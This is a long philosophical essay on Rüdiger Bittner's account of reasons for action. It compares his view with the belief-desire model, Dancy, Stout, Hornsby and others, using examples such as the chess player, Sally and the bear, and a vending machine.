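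T. M. Scanlon, quoted in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, describes a different pair of roles. Philosophers commonly suppose that desires both move people to act and give them normative reasons. One could accept that a desire both sets a goal and starts an action but deny that wanting something counts in favour of getting it.

### From Plato's chariot to Hume

Bittner thinks that the model owes its survival to tradition. Philosophers usually trace it to Hume, who held that reason directs the impulse to act but does not produce it. In his second chapter, *Sources of the Desire/Belief Thesis* (2001), Bittner argues that Hume has no credible argument for this and must be relying on older assumptions, which come from Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a chariot, with desires as the horses that pull it and reason as the charioteer who steers. Hume's modern version, as Willaschek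 describes it, limits reason to choosing the means of satisfying desires that neither have nor need a rational justification. Bittner understands the picture's appeal, since people can act in accordance with how things are if reason directs their desires. He still wants to abandon it because it makes one part of the soul dominate another.

Pippin finds this history hasty. On the Socratic view, people always do what they think best, and Bittner objects that reason would then need desires of its own, which he calls "incomprehensible". Pippin answers that Socrates, Aristotle and McDowell need not give reason such desires. They can say that experience and education teach people what is good, so that they learn to respond directly to the situations they meet. Bittner believes something close to this, so some of the tradition he attacks may be on his side. Tracing an idea to Plato also does not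 refute it, and Turner would not refute it either by showing that it belongs to one culture.

### What is dubious about a belief

The objections above do not show that beliefs are "dubious mental entities", Turner's phrase in summarising Bittner's critique, because a thing can exist even if it is badly explained. In *Was Sally’s reason for running from the bear that she thought it...*, Rowland Stout, who agrees with Bittner that reasons are normally facts about the world, gives a more direct ground for suspicion.

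Sally thinks that a bear is chasing her, and she runs. Suppose that a friend also thinks that a bear is chasing Sally. If they literally share one belief, it is not a state of Sally's mind in the way that Smith needs. If each has her own, we can ask what happens when Sally stops believing that a bear is chasing her and then, a minute later, believes it again. Either her old belief has come back or she has acquired a new one with the same content, and Stout thinks that nothing in our talk of beliefs settles which. To say that Sally *has a belief* is only another way of saying that she believes something, so we do not first find the belief and then conclude that she believes it.

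Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how we would count beliefs. Hunter thinks believing is like being tall. We can count the chairs in a room but not the "talls", and it makes little sense to ask whether a chair's tallness this afternoon is the same tallness it had this morning. A woman who believes that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue may have two reasons for believing it, but she cannot have two believings of it the way she has two lungs. Anthony Kenny made the same point about character when he said it is a mistake to ask how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had.

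Hunter replies that when people say things like "she has two beliefs about the streetcar", they are counting *what* she believes. The word "belief" can mean either what she believes or her believing it, so the two are easy to confuse. The word "possession" is less likely to cause this confusion. If Ingrid owns twenty books, she has twenty possessions, and nobody feels a need to decide whether she has twenty ownings or one.

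Functionalists have an answer to this objection. They hold that a belief is whatever occupies a certain causal role, as Paterson (2018) describes in *Doxastic Dispositions*. If some state of Sally's brain plays that role, that state can be counted, and whether it lasted through the minute when she felt safe is a question about her brain. But this answer requires brains to have separate states that correspond to separate beliefs, which functionalists cannot simply assume. Beliefs might also cause actions even if they cannot be counted or tracked exactly, just as clouds cause rain even though nobody can say exactly how many are in the sky or whether the cloud over the hill is the one that was over the sea an hour ago.

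Even if Hunter is right, his argument counts only against the picture of belief as an item in the mind that moves the body. It could still be true that Sally ran because she believed that a bear was chasing her. A man's being tall can explain why he hit his head, although nobody can count his tallness. Hunter himself thinks that people believe things and act in the light of what they believe. He even denies that believing is a disposition, because standard dispositions such as solubility affect what a thing has the power to cause, whereas he thinks that believing gives people reasons to use powers they already have.

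*Eliminativists* go much further and deny that anybody believes anything. Paul Churchland argued in "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981) that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of why people behave as they do, and a poor one. He said it explained almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, had barely advanced since the ancient Greeks, and fitted badly with neuroscience. He expected a better theory to replace it, as modern chemistry replaced the theory that burning things give off phlogiston.

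Stephen Stich defended a related view in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He describes Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated but no longer knew whether he was dead. Stich asks whether she believed that McKinley had been assassinated. He thinks we answer such questions by judging how similar someone's state is to our own, and that the standard of similarity shifts with the context. He concludes that a science of the mind would do better without the category of belief. He later gave up this eliminativist conclusion, arguing in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) that beliefs might exist even if the everyday theory of them is badly wrong.

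Both arguments depend partly on what science finds in the future. If researchers found brain states that did most of what people ordinarily say beliefs do, Churchland's case would be much weaker. Stout's point about Sally would be less affected, because it concerns what people mean when they say she has a belief.

### Whether a mental state can be a good reason

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Dancy argues that even if beliefs exist, they are the wrong kind of thing to be the reasons for which people normally act. His premise, which he calls the *normative constraint*, is that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of the action: "it must in this sense be possible to act for a good reason". The fact that a bear is chasing Sally counts in favour of her running, but the fact that she believes this normally does not, so it is not normally her reason. According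 to Darwall's *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), Dancy also holds that neither the state of wanting something nor the fact that one wants it is ever a motivating reason.

Stout supports the point about belief with the example of a football referee. Injury time aside, the rule is to blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have been played, not when one *believes* they have been. A referee who blows it after 85 minutes, thinking time is up, has made a mistake, but if the rule were about his beliefs, he would have followed it perfectly. To follow the actual rule, he has to look at his watch rather than examine his own mind.

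A belief can be evidence, and so may seem to count in favour of an action. Suppose Susan is walking with Sally and sees no bear, but notices that Sally thinks there is one. It may be sensible for Susan to run. Stout accepts this but argues that Sally's belief gives Sally herself no additional reason to run. If she has grounds for thinking there is a bear, those grounds are already her reason to run, and if she has no grounds, believing it does not supply any.

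Smith argued that a motivating reason must be "psychologically real" and therefore a psychological state. Stout suggests that a fact can be psychologically real for Sally simply because she believes it. This removes one motive for psychologism, although Stout's suggestion still refers to what Sally believes.

Bittner cannot use Dancy's argument as it stands, because he denies that reasons are normative. On his account, even a very bad reason is a reason if someone acts in response to it. So he has to base his case on what Sally is responding to, without assuming that her reason must be capable of being good.

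The most promising reply to Dancy is that a mental state can have a good reason as its content. If Sally correctly believes that a bear is chasing her, what she believes counts in favour of running, even if her believing it does not. Her belief can then move her and still be connected to a good reason. Dancy objects that this reply uses the idea of a good motivating reason without showing that the idea makes sense. Stout thinks this objection doesn't apply to Smith's view, because Smith's motivating reasons need not count in favour of anything.

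Stout raises a different objection to the reply, which is that if facts justify the action while mental states cause it, reasoning ends before the person acts. The referee reasons from the time on his watch to a belief, and that belief then merely causes him to blow the whistle. But a defender of the model can say that this later step is also sensitive to reasons. The referee blows the whistle because of what he believes, and if he had believed that five minutes remained, he would have let the game go on.

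In *Determined by Reasons* (2018), Susanne Mantel holds that when someone feeds Paul because he is hungry, the normative reason is the fact that Paul is hungry, and the motivating reason is the content of the belief that he is. The two correspond but are not identical, because contents are more finely divided than facts. If Paul is Peter's son, the fact that Paul is hungry is also the fact that Peter's son is hungry, but someone can believe that Paul is hungry without believing that Peter's son is.

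A reviewer of *Determined by Reasons* doubts that ordinary people recognise two kinds of reason here. One person feeds Paul because Paul is hungry, and another eats a sandwich in front of him, also because Paul is hungry, to make him suffer. The second person behaves badly, but it seems odd to conclude that Paul's hunger is a different kind of reason for that person. Kiesewetter (2018), in *Normative und motivierende Gründe*, also rejects Mantel's division and argues that when people act for a normative reason, it is identical with one of their motivating reasons. His thesis concerns only people who act for a normative reason, so it does not cover Othello, who acted on an infidelity that never happened.

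## Bittner's account of reasons and of the agent who selects them

Bittner's model case of acting for a reason is a chess move. A bishop threatens a player's rook, so she moves a pawn to protect it. As Willaschek sets out the example, her reason is the danger to the rook, and moving the pawn *for* that reason is moving it in response to the danger. If asked why she moved the pawn, she would say, "Because the bishop was threatening my rook." Bittner thinks this answer is complete, so we don't need to translate it into a desire to keep the rook and a belief that the pawn will save it.

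He generalises from this case. A reason for which someone acts is "something to which the action is a response". The player must be aware of what she responds to, and a true story must connect it with what she does. But the reason does not cause her action, and having a reason does not mean that she ought to act on it.

### What can be a reason

In his sixth chapter, *Any State or Event May Be a Reason for Which Somebody Does Something* (2001), Bittner puts no limit on the kinds of states and events that people can respond to. A driver stops because the police ordered him to. A guest stays late because David is in high spirits. Facts about the agent can also be reasons, as when someone turns down a steak because he does not eat meat. Bittner even accepts mental states as reasons in the few cases where people treat their own minds like any other fact they have to deal with. His example is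 a person who keeps his cigarettes in the letterbox to smoke less.

Chess raises a difficulty for this liberal view. John Rawls introduced the notion of a *constitutive rule*, a rule without which an activity could not exist, and Charles Taylor and John Searle took it up. One might argue that without a rule about how bishops move, there would be just two pieces of wood on a board and no threat to respond to. Philosophers who argue this way conclude that actions and the reasons for them derive from particular systems of meaning. Bittner replies that there are no constitutive rules and that we can learn only from experience what is a reason for what. Rules and customs can still be reasons. For example, a player who leaves a bad move standing may be responding to the rule against taking moves back.

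In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pippin doubts that Bittner can do without meanings so easily, since the player responds to a threatening move and not to the movement of a wooden piece. Bittner could answer that the threat is as much a fact as the position of the piece, because people do play by these rules and her opponent can take the rook next turn. That seems right, but the player needs to do more than see where the bishop is. Someone who had never heard of chess could see that equally well and have no idea that anything was in danger.

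### What the player has to be aware of

According to Willaschek, Bittner requires of the agent only that she have some awareness, in the widest sense, of the circumstance that is her reason. She need not be thinking about it when she acts, or know that it is what she is responding to.

Suppose the player is in a hurry and moves the pawn almost without thinking. Afterwards she says she wanted to open a line for her queen. A friend who has watched her play for years disagrees, because the player always pushes that pawn when something attacks the rook. On Bittner's account, the friend may be right. Willaschek compares what people say about their own reasons to autobiography, which is a historical source but seldom the whole history.

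This makes Bittner's notion of a reason broader than the usual one of a motivating reason, since the hurried player would deny that the threat was her reason for moving. Butterfill distinguishes purposive actions that people do without awareness of reasons from those that they do because they are aware of reasons. The hurried player does not fit neatly into either group, because she is aware of the danger to her rook but not aware that it is why she moved.

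### A true story instead of a cause

Davidson challenged his opponents to say what makes one of a person's reasons the reason she acted on, if not that it caused the action. Bittner answers that a true history connects the action with that reason. He compares explaining an action to the work of a historian, who makes an event understandable by describing what came before it.

Such an explanation does not rely on a law. Players often leave a threatened rook where it is, and we can understand why this player moved without knowing a generalisation about rooks and pawns. Experience of the game does help, since, as Willaschek notes, an onlooker who knows nothing about chess cannot tell whether the player is responding to the threat or to something else. Bittner infers that there can be no general theory of what connects reasons with actions, only particular stories that people learn to tell and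 to check.

Bittner does not deny that actions have causes, but he leaves finding them to physiologists. The two tasks are not entirely separate, though. A physiologist explaining why the chess player's arm moved would at some point have to mention what the player saw on the board, so the bishop would be part of the causal explanation too.

A history does not fully meet Davidson's challenge. Suppose that moving the pawn both protects the rook and opens a line for the queen, and that the player has noticed both. Suppose also that she had her hand on a knight, saw the bishop, drew her hand back, and then moved the pawn. This history is good evidence that she was responding to the threat, but it does not settle the matter, because after drawing her hand back she could have caught sight of the open line and moved the pawn for that. To rule this out, the history has to include the statement that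 she moved the pawn *because of* the threat, which is the statement we wanted to understand.

Pippin gives a similar example, in which he might regularly stop work and have a beer when the college chapel bells ring at five. He would be reacting to the bells in some sense, but he would not cite them to explain his drinking. Bittner cannot appeal to what Pippin would say, since Bittner allows that people can be wrong about their reasons. He could look at more of the history, such as what Pippin does on days when the bells are silent. If Pippin still opens a beer at five, he was probably only using the bells to tell the time. But a causalist would use the same evidence to find out whether the bells cause the drinking, and Bittner has not explained what else it could be evidence of.

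Bittner admits that he cannot explain the relation between a reason and the action done for it. On his view, historical explanations are a distinct kind that cannot be reduced to any other. Davidson similarly could not say what it is for attitudes to cause an action "in the right way", so Bittner is not obviously worse off. But Bittner has not supplied the rival account of "because" that Davidson thought was missing. He has given the relation a different name and described how we find evidence for it.

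Pippin also asks how far back the history has to go. A life story explains little about a person's concerns on its own. There may be societies in which "because I am a citizen" or "because I am a banker" is a satisfactory justification, but we would have to know a good deal about the society to understand it. Bittner considers this outside his topic.

### Reasons as invitations

Bittner departs furthest from common opinion in claiming that "there is nothing normative about reasons one has". Most philosophers think that having a reason to do something counts at least somewhat towards having to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative reasons as helping to explain whether a person ought to, must, or may do something. Bittner compares a reason to an open invitation. The player can accept the invitation by protecting her rook, and if she doesn't, nothing has gone wrong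 as far as reasons are concerned.

Bittner accepts that there are norms, such as those of morality and traffic regulations, and that a player who ignores the threat may be playing badly by the standards of good chess. He denies only that a person falls short simply by not doing what she has reason to do. He sees reproaching people for this as an attempt to control and manipulate them.

Bittner thinks his account could change how people see themselves. He replaces Plato's charioteer with an ability to respond to circumstances, which people share with many animals: "Rational agents are animals sniffing their way through the world." He adds that they do not control what they encounter, and suggests that they may find it liberating to stop trying to impose reason on themselves.

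### How facts become reasons

The player is aware of much besides the bishop. She knows that it is raining, that she has twelve minutes left, that her opponent is wearing a new jacket, and that one of his knights is unprotected. Any of these could be someone's reason for doing something. Why does she respond to the danger to her rook and not to the others?

Bittner answers in the seventh chapter, *Reasons for Which People Do Things Are Normally not Qualities of the Agent* (2001), that the agent's qualities, such as eagerness, belief and expectation, determine which of the many possible reasons she acts for. Willaschek's longer list includes desires, aims, interests and obligations. Bittner insists that these qualities do not become reasons themselves by determining which reasons a person acts for.

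Suppose a father is playing chess against his seven-year-old daughter. He notices that her bishop threatens his rook, but he leaves the rook where it is because he would like her to win. He and the tournament player face the same threat and are equally aware of it, but it is a reason to move a pawn only for the tournament player. The father's wish explains the difference, but in Bittner's view the wish is not itself something he responds to.

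Bittner's inference is sound, because something can help determine which fact is a person's reason without being that reason. The influence of desires on what people respond to therefore does not prove that desires are reasons, though some desires may still be reasons.

Turner describes Bittner's agents as "reason-selectors", a phrase that comes from Bittner. The published abstract of Bittner's seventh chapter contains the sentence "We are reason selectors, but the reasons are still 'out there'", and PhilArchive's record of the chapter dates from 2016, before Turner's article appeared. Turner adds the idea that agents select the states or events they are disposed to respond to.

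Turner's summary differs from Bittner's account in two other ways. Turner describes reasons as responses to states or events, whereas for Bittner the state or event is the reason and the action is the response. Turner also takes Bittner to be removing the explanatory role of beliefs, but Bittner lists belief among the qualities that determine which reasons people act for. If a player's beliefs help explain why one fact rather than another became her reason, they have an explanatory role, even though they are not her reasons.

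### Whether selecting is something people do

Turner's use of "select" could mean a deliberate choice, as when a captain selects a team, or sorting without choice, as when a sieve selects small stones. If a player's dispositions already determine which facts she responds to, it is hard to see what is left for her to select.

Kieran Setiya is among the philosophers who think that "we choose the reasons on which we act". For example, he might believe that a book gives its author a kind of immortality, and that this is a good reason to write one, but still write his book for some other reason. He says it is up to him which reason he acts on. Sinhababu tries to fit such choices into the belief-desire model. He suggests that a desire about one's own desires can block one of them, so that the person is moved by another instead.

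In *Controlling our Reasons*, Keeling finds it implausible that people choose their reasons in this way. Suppose someone offers you twenty euros to bake a loaf for the reason that it would make him happy, and not for your own enjoyment. You can easily bake the loaf, but you can't decide to do it for the reason he specified and collect the money.

If selecting were an action, Bittner would face a regress. If the player selected the danger to her rook as her reason, and did so for a reason, then on his account she would be responding to a further fact, perhaps that she had already lost a knight. But she was aware of many facts that might have guided her selection, so she must have selected this one too, in response to yet another fact, and so on. She would have to make an endless series of selections before she could move the pawn.

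Bittner can avoid the regress by treating selection as sensitivity, and he seems to intend this. He calls agents "differentially sensitive action-producers", which suggests that the player does not choose to find the threat important. She responds to it, and pays no attention to the jacket, because of what she is like.

Joseph Raz gives a reason for thinking that explanations can stop there. *Beyond Rationalism: How Reasons Explain Action* presents him as holding that a person's reasons often fail to single out one action. Her reasons can still help explain what she did, but something other than a reason explains why she did it rather than an alternative. If two pawns would protect the rook equally well, the danger explains why the player moved one of them, and habit may explain why she moved the one on the left. Raz is discussing the choice between actions, but the same thought applies to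 the choice between reasons. A quality of the player, rather than a further reason, can ultimately explain why the threat mattered to her.

The sieve is an incomplete picture of people, however. A coach may convince the player that she defends too much, so that after a few months she no longer protects a rook just because something attacks it. In one of Keeling's cases, Julia volunteers for a charity to improve her CV. After reading some ethics, she decides that this is a bad reason and carries on because the work helps others. Keeling argues that people have a kind of control over their reasons because they can respond to considerations about how good those reasons are.

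Keeling also faces a regress, since Julia might have reasons for thinking that one reason is better than another, and further reasons for accepting those. Keeling answers that people only need to be *able* to examine their reasons and do not have to do so every time. The chain will often end in a basic principle about what counts as a good reason. If it continues, people may still be able to follow it, since a parent can keep answering a child's "why?" until their patience runs out.

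Bittner could accept most of this. Julia responds to what she has read, and as a result she becomes someone who responds to other people's needs. But she changed by judging that her original reason was bad, and Bittner has no place for such a judgment in his account of what a reason is. He does recognise moral norms, but he would have to say that she was applying them to a reason that was in itself neither good nor bad.

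### The vending machine

If selecting is only sensitivity, it is not clear that an agent needs a mind. Pippin points out that ducks, and perhaps computers, have reasons in Bittner's sense. He adds the example of a Coke machine, which detects that someone has inserted a coin. The machine has a history, since engineers built it to work in a certain way, and given that history the coin calls for a can of Coke. So the machine seems to dispense the can for a reason. Pippin is not sure whether Bittner would regard this as a counterexample or as confirmation of how humble rational agency is.

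Bittner would find it hard to exclude the vending machine by appealing to sensitivity, because it accepts coins, rejects washers and is unaffected by the weather. An appeal to history does not obviously help either. Bittner could say that the relevant history belongs to the engineers, who wanted to sell drinks, and that the machine only carries out their purpose. But a duckling that hides from a hawk the first time it sees one has not learnt to do so from experience, and Bittner presumably wants to count its hiding as a response.

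The awareness condition looks more promising. The player has many uses for the information that her rook is in danger. She can move a pawn, move the rook, counterattack, offer a draw, or groan. If she remembers the position, she can avoid it in next week's game. The Coke machine only counts the coin and releases a can. Someone might therefore say that the player is aware of the threat while the machine merely reacts to the coin.

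This is a plausible way to tell them apart, but to exclude the machine, Bittner would have to require more than awareness "in the widest sense". Information that a person can combine with many different aims is very like what defenders of the belief-desire model call a belief. Strengthening the condition in this way therefore weakens his claim to have explained action without beliefs.

Bittner might instead appeal to the comparison of a reason to an invitation, which one can turn down. The player can leave her rook where it is, but a working machine cannot keep the coin and decide not to release the can. But if turning down a reason means responding to some other fact instead, then a machine that does not release cans when its temperature is too high also turns down reasons. If it means that the agent decides, then she has more control than Bittner says rational agents have.

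The remaining option is to accept that the Coke machine acts for reasons too. Some of the oddity would then be verbal, since people already say that the machine gave them a can because they put a coin in. But Stout distinguishes a reason why something happens from a reason for someone to do something. A leak in the tap is a reason why the water runs out of the tank, but it would be absurd to suppose that the water has a reason to run out. Bittner set out to explain what it is to act for a reason, and if his account applies equally to the chess player and the machine, it has left out what the player saw in moving the pawn. Willaschek also wonders whether an account that covers both animals and people is too broad, though he does not pursue the question. If Butterfill is right that there are two kinds of purposive action, Bittner may have given a good account of the kind that requires no awareness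 of reasons and mistaken it for an account of both.

### Is "response" a neutral word?

Stout objects to Bittner's denial that reasons are normative. He says the word "response" already has a normative sense, because responses can be appropriate or inappropriate, while mere reactions, such as sneezing at pepper, cannot. Pippin notices that Bittner uses normative language elsewhere in the book, writing that states of the world "call for" a response and speaking of failing to deliver something that is "due". If there is never anything wrong with ignoring one's reasons, it is unclear how anything could be due.

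One of Pippin's two cases is a chess player who answers a threat by moving a pawn four squares diagonally. We would say that he ought not to have done so, and Pippin takes this to be a failure to respond properly to the player's reasons. But the player has broken a rule that he accepted when he sat down to play, and Bittner recognises that particular practices have norms. The example does not show that reasons as such also have a norm attached to them.

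In Pippin's other case, a teacher believes that a student's answer calls for howling like a wolf. No rule of any game forbids this, but Pippin wants to say that the teacher would be wrong, whatever his history. Bittner can agree that the howling is absurd and unkind. But if the teacher howls in response to the answer, the answer is his reason, and his foolishness doesn't make the explanation any worse. Bittner's denial holds as long as we are explaining something a person has actually done.

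Stout gives the example of a West Ham football hooligan who attacks a man for being a Chelsea supporter. We can accept that the man's support for Chelsea was the hooligan's reason without thinking that it counted in favour of the attack.

Reasons that people have but do not act on are more difficult for Bittner, because there is no action whose history we could tell. Suppose that the hooligan is ill and stays at home. What makes it true that he has a reason to attack Chelsea supporters? Stout considers three things we might mean:

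- *Some* system of justification recommends attacking them.
- The hooligan's own system recommends it.
- Attacking them really is the thing to do.

Stout thinks that Bittner's statements about reasons are weak claims of the first kind. But for almost any action, there is some possible system, however bad, that recommends it, so on this reading almost everyone has a reason to do almost everything. Bittner could make the claim more informative by tying it to what the hooligan is like. He does say that a course of action may not really "fit" a person, who can be mistaken in thinking that something invites him to act. But if an action can fit or fail to fit a person, there is a standard that the person can get wrong. The standard may be modest, and Stout accepts that having a reason to do something does not by itself mean that one should do it. Even a modest standard, though, is hard to reconcile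 with the claim that nothing about reasons is normative.

### Whether desires have come back

To explain why the tournament player and the father act differently, we have to mention what each of them wants, as with the watch in the shop window. Pippin charges that this makes Bittner's account a form of *internalism*, which Bittner claims to reject. In Bernard Williams's version, a person has a reason to do something only if she is already motivated to do it or could become so by reasoning from her present motivations. Williams counted many things as motivations, including concerns and commitments. Bittner denies that reasons have any necessary connection with motivation, and thinks Williams goes wrong by treating reasons as causes. But he also says that a person's desires, aims and commitments determine which facts can be her reasons. Pippin sees no real difference between this and Williams's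 view, and thinks Bittner's account is better for it.

He seems right that they are close, but they are not quite the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that internalism is a thesis about normative reasons, and Bittner does not think that reasons are normative. Internalism also does not commit anyone to the belief-desire model. One can hold that the exhibition in Paris counts in favour of Mona's trip only because she likes art, and still say that her reason for going is the exhibition and not her liking for art.

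Willaschek concludes that Bittner's account does not collapse into the belief-desire model, since the player's reason is still the danger to her rook and not her attitudes. This answers the charge of collapse if the dispute is about which things are reasons, but it doesn't settle whether Bittner can explain the player's action with fewer elements than Davidson used.

The two explanations have much the same parts. Davidson would say that she wanted to keep the rook and believed that moving the pawn would protect it. Bittner would say that the rook was in danger, that she was aware of this, and that she was the sort of player to whom it mattered. He also has to explain why she moved that pawn and not one on the other side of the board. The obvious explanation is that only that pawn could protect the rook and she was aware of this too. So he needs counterparts to both the desire and the belief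 about how to satisfy it.

Bittner's account still differs from Davidson's in three ways. Bittner explains her move by the danger, which has to exist, whereas Davidson needs only her belief in it. Bittner's list of qualities is open, so eagerness or an obligation can help explain her move without our having to call it a desire. And he does not say that her attitudes cause the movement. But to predict what she would do if something changed, he has to use the same information as his opponents. If we learn that she has been bribed to lose, we expect her to leave the rook alone, and we could not infer this from the position on the board. The bribe is also a fact about the world to which she may respond, but only if she is the kind of person who cares more about the money than about the game.

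The collapse is therefore partial. Bittner can defend his different view of what her reason is, but he has not shown how to explain her move without mentioning anything she wants or cares about.

### What the awareness condition concedes to belief

Two chess players can face the same position, want equally badly to win, and know the game equally well. One notices that a bishop threatens her rook and protects the rook, while the other overlooks the threat and loses hers. The threat is there for both players, so it cannot explain why they act differently. They act differently because only one of them is aware of the threat.

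Bittner can say that awareness merely puts the player in a position to respond and is no part of her reason. Joseph Raz, whom Stout quotes with approval, takes a similar view. He says that facts should guide people and that the fact itself is the reason, but that a person must believe a fact before being guided by it. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must grant that the player could not have acted for this reason without some belief about the bishop.

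Bittner's condition is weak enough to suggest that there could be awareness without belief. The hurried player had no conscious thought about her rook, and a duck may be aware of a dog without having an opinion about dogs. But belief need not be conscious either. On the dispositional view, a person can believe something simply by being ready to act as if it were true and to be surprised if it turned out to be false. If the hurried player would have been surprised to learn that the bishop could not reach her rook, a dispositionalist would say that she believed it could.

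How she is aware of it also matters. She may know that the bishop is on a certain square without realising that it threatens anything, and then she will not protect the rook. So we have to say not just that she was aware of the bishop but that she was aware *that it threatened her rook*, and we use clauses of this form to report beliefs.

Awareness, unlike belief, is factive. A chess player can believe that a bishop threatens her rook when it does not, but she cannot be aware of a threat that does not exist. If she protects her rook against an imaginary threat, she therefore fails to meet Bittner's condition, and he concludes that she did not act for a reason but only thought that she did.

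## What explains an action based on a mistake

A chess player moves a pawn to protect her rook from a bishop. She has overlooked that the bishop cannot move, because it is shielding its own king. Willaschek uses this case to ask whether Bittner can really exclude the player's attitudes from her reason. If the rook had been in danger, Bittner would say that the danger was her reason. But the rook was safe, so it seems obvious to cite her mistaken belief that it was in danger.

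Philosophers who hold that reasons are mental states draw much of their argument from actions based on mistakes. In one version of an example, Sally runs because she thinks a bear is chasing her, but there is no bear.

### The argument from false belief

In *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it...*, Stout sets out the argument in four steps. He adapts it from Dancy, who described it in order to reject it.

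1. When no bear is chasing Sally, her reason for running is not that a bear is chasing her.
2. So in that case her reason can only be that she believes a bear is chasing her.
3. Whether a belief is true or false should not affect the form of the explanation.
4. So even when a bear really is chasing Sally, her reason for running is that she believes it, and not that a bear is chasing her.

To see the appeal of this, suppose two hikers on neighbouring paths are equally convinced that a bear is behind them. A bear is chasing only one of them, but neither has looked round. They run equally fast, and they would say the same thing if a ranger stopped them. They seem to be running for the same reason, and what they share is a belief.

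The third step comes from Bernard Williams, but he did not draw this conclusion from it. He described a man who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a glass of petrol for gin, adds tonic and drinks it. Williams thought the man had no reason to drink what was in the glass, but would have had one if it had held gin. In both cases, he thought, we can explain why the man drank it in the same way, by citing what he wanted and believed. Stout thinks Dancy, and Bittner after him, misread Williams on this point.

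The conclusion about Sally requires a principle about her reasons, not just about the form of the explanation. Stout supplies the principle that any reason Sally has for running when her belief is false is also a reason she has when it is true, and vice versa. If so, the bear cannot be her reason even when it exists, because it is not her reason when it doesn't.

Psychologism is the conclusion of the argument. Its opponents give different accounts of Sally's reason in the two situations:

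| | Her reason if there is a bear | Her reason if there is no bear |
|---|---|---|
| **Psychologism** | She believes a bear is chasing her | She believes a bear is chasing her |
| **Dancy** | A bear is chasing her | A bear is chasing her |
| **Disjunctive view, exclusive version** | A bear is chasing her | She believes a bear is chasing her |
| **Disjunctive view, inclusive version** | Both | She believes a bear is chasing her |
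| **Apparent reasons, and Bittner** | A bear is chasing her | She has none |

### Whether a falsehood can be a reason

Dancy rejected step 1. In *Practical Reality* (2000), he held that Sally's reason is that a bear is chasing her, even when no bear is. Drake's thesis *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality* (2017), which Dancy supervised, gives an example that makes this sound natural. Edmund skates only near the edge of a pond, and when you ask him why, he says that the ice in the middle is thin. You skate out later and find that it is not. You have learned that Edmund was wrong about the ice, but Drake thinks you have no cause to wonder what his reason really was.

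A problem arises when Edmund's reason has to explain what he did. A form of statement is *factive* if it can be true only when the clause inside it is true. Most philosophers think explanations are factive. In Drake's example, a flying baseball cannot explain a broken window if there was no baseball. But Dancy also held that a person's reason explains her action, so he had to say that what explains Sally's running is that a bear is chasing her, even though no bear is chasing her. He thought he could say this because he did not regard explanations of action as causal. Stout calls this position a last resort.

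Dancy gave up this claim in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his new position is that Sally's running is explained by the fact that she ran *for the reason that* a bear was chasing her. He thinks this whole statement can be true even though no bear was chasing her, so explanations can be factive after all. But Sally's reason then no longer explains her running. Her reason is that a bear is chasing her, and the explanation is that she ran for that reason. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, finds the new formula only slightly less paradoxical than the old one. It is also hard to see what could make it true that Sally ran for that reason when there is no bear in the forest, unless it is partly that she believed a bear was chasing her.

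Drake defends a position close to Dancy's by distinguishing *being* an explanation from *contributing* to one. Suppose a ferry stays in port because a gale is forecast, and the day turns out calm. The gale does not explain the cancellation, since no gale occurred, but we could not give the explanation without mentioning the gale that was forecast. Similarly, the thin ice may contribute to explaining why Edmund keeps to the edge. This seems right, but the gale contributes through a fact about the forecast. The thin ice presumably contributes through a fact about Edmund, and Drake himself holds that nobody can act for a reason without at least believing it to be so.

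Philosophers also disagree about whether "his reason was that..." is factive. Peter Unger thought it inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close, but that the store wasn't going to close. In a similar example from Alvarez, Ellie pushes you because she thinks you are stepping on her toes. It sounds odd to say, "Ellie's reason is that you are stepping on her toes, although you are not," but not to say that she *believes* you are, although you are not. People also take back claims about reasons. If I say that Lisa's reason for going to a party is that James will be there, and you tell me that he won't, I would normally say instead that she thinks he will.

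Drake sees no inconsistency. Following James Pryor, he compares "John's reason was that..." with "John's belief was that...", where the clause specifies what John believed and need not be true. He also finds that the usual accounts of motivating reasons, such as a consideration that persuaded someone to act or a premise in their reasoning, allow those reasons to be false, since people can reason from false premises.

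The examples suggest that how an explanation sounds doesn't settle much. Someone who corrects herself about Lisa may do so only because "James will be there" sounds like her own prediction.

In another of Drake's cases, Aria calls off her wedding in response to the consideration that her fiancé has been unfaithful. Someone told this could still sensibly ask whether he had been. Bittner also describes actions as responses, but his agents respond to states and events, and if the fiancé was faithful, there is no infidelity for Aria to respond to. Bittner could deal with mistakes easily if he let people respond to considerations, true or false. But a false consideration that moves Aria to act is something she believes, and Bittner wanted reasons to be things in the world.

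### One kind of reason or two

Someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 can still avoid the conclusion by denying that Sally's reasons are the same whether or not there is a bear. John McDowell had argued something similar about perception. When it looks to someone as if there is a bear, either she sees a bear or it merely seems to her that she does, and McDowell denied that the two cases have a common core. This view is called *disjunctive* because it has the form "either this or that".

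Jennifer Hornsby applies the idea to reasons for acting. Her example is Sam, who goes to a café on Beech Street to meet Ann. If Ann is there, we can give Sam's reason by stating a fact, and if she isn't, we can still give it by saying what he believes. Hornsby accepts that in the second case there was no reason for Sam to go to Beech Street "even though he did it for a reason". She grants that this sounds paradoxical, but thinks it no longer does once we see that "reason" is used differently in the two parts of the claim.

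Hornsby's readers disagree about what she takes Sam's reason to be when Ann is not in the café. Alvarez reads her as saying that it is *what* he believes, the falsehood that Ann is in the café, which would mean she agrees with Dancy. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, reads her as saying that it is his *believing* this, or the fact that he believes it. On Singh's reading, Hornsby rejects psychologism except for actions based on a mistake.

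Stout uses Sally's case to raise a problem for that compromise. If her reason for running is the bear when there is one, and her believing there is a bear when there isn't, then a real bear would deprive her of a reason she would otherwise have had, and it is hard to see how being right could do that. Saying that she has both reasons when the bear is real would avoid this problem, but then her running seems to be justified twice over, and the bear adds nothing if her believing was enough on its own.

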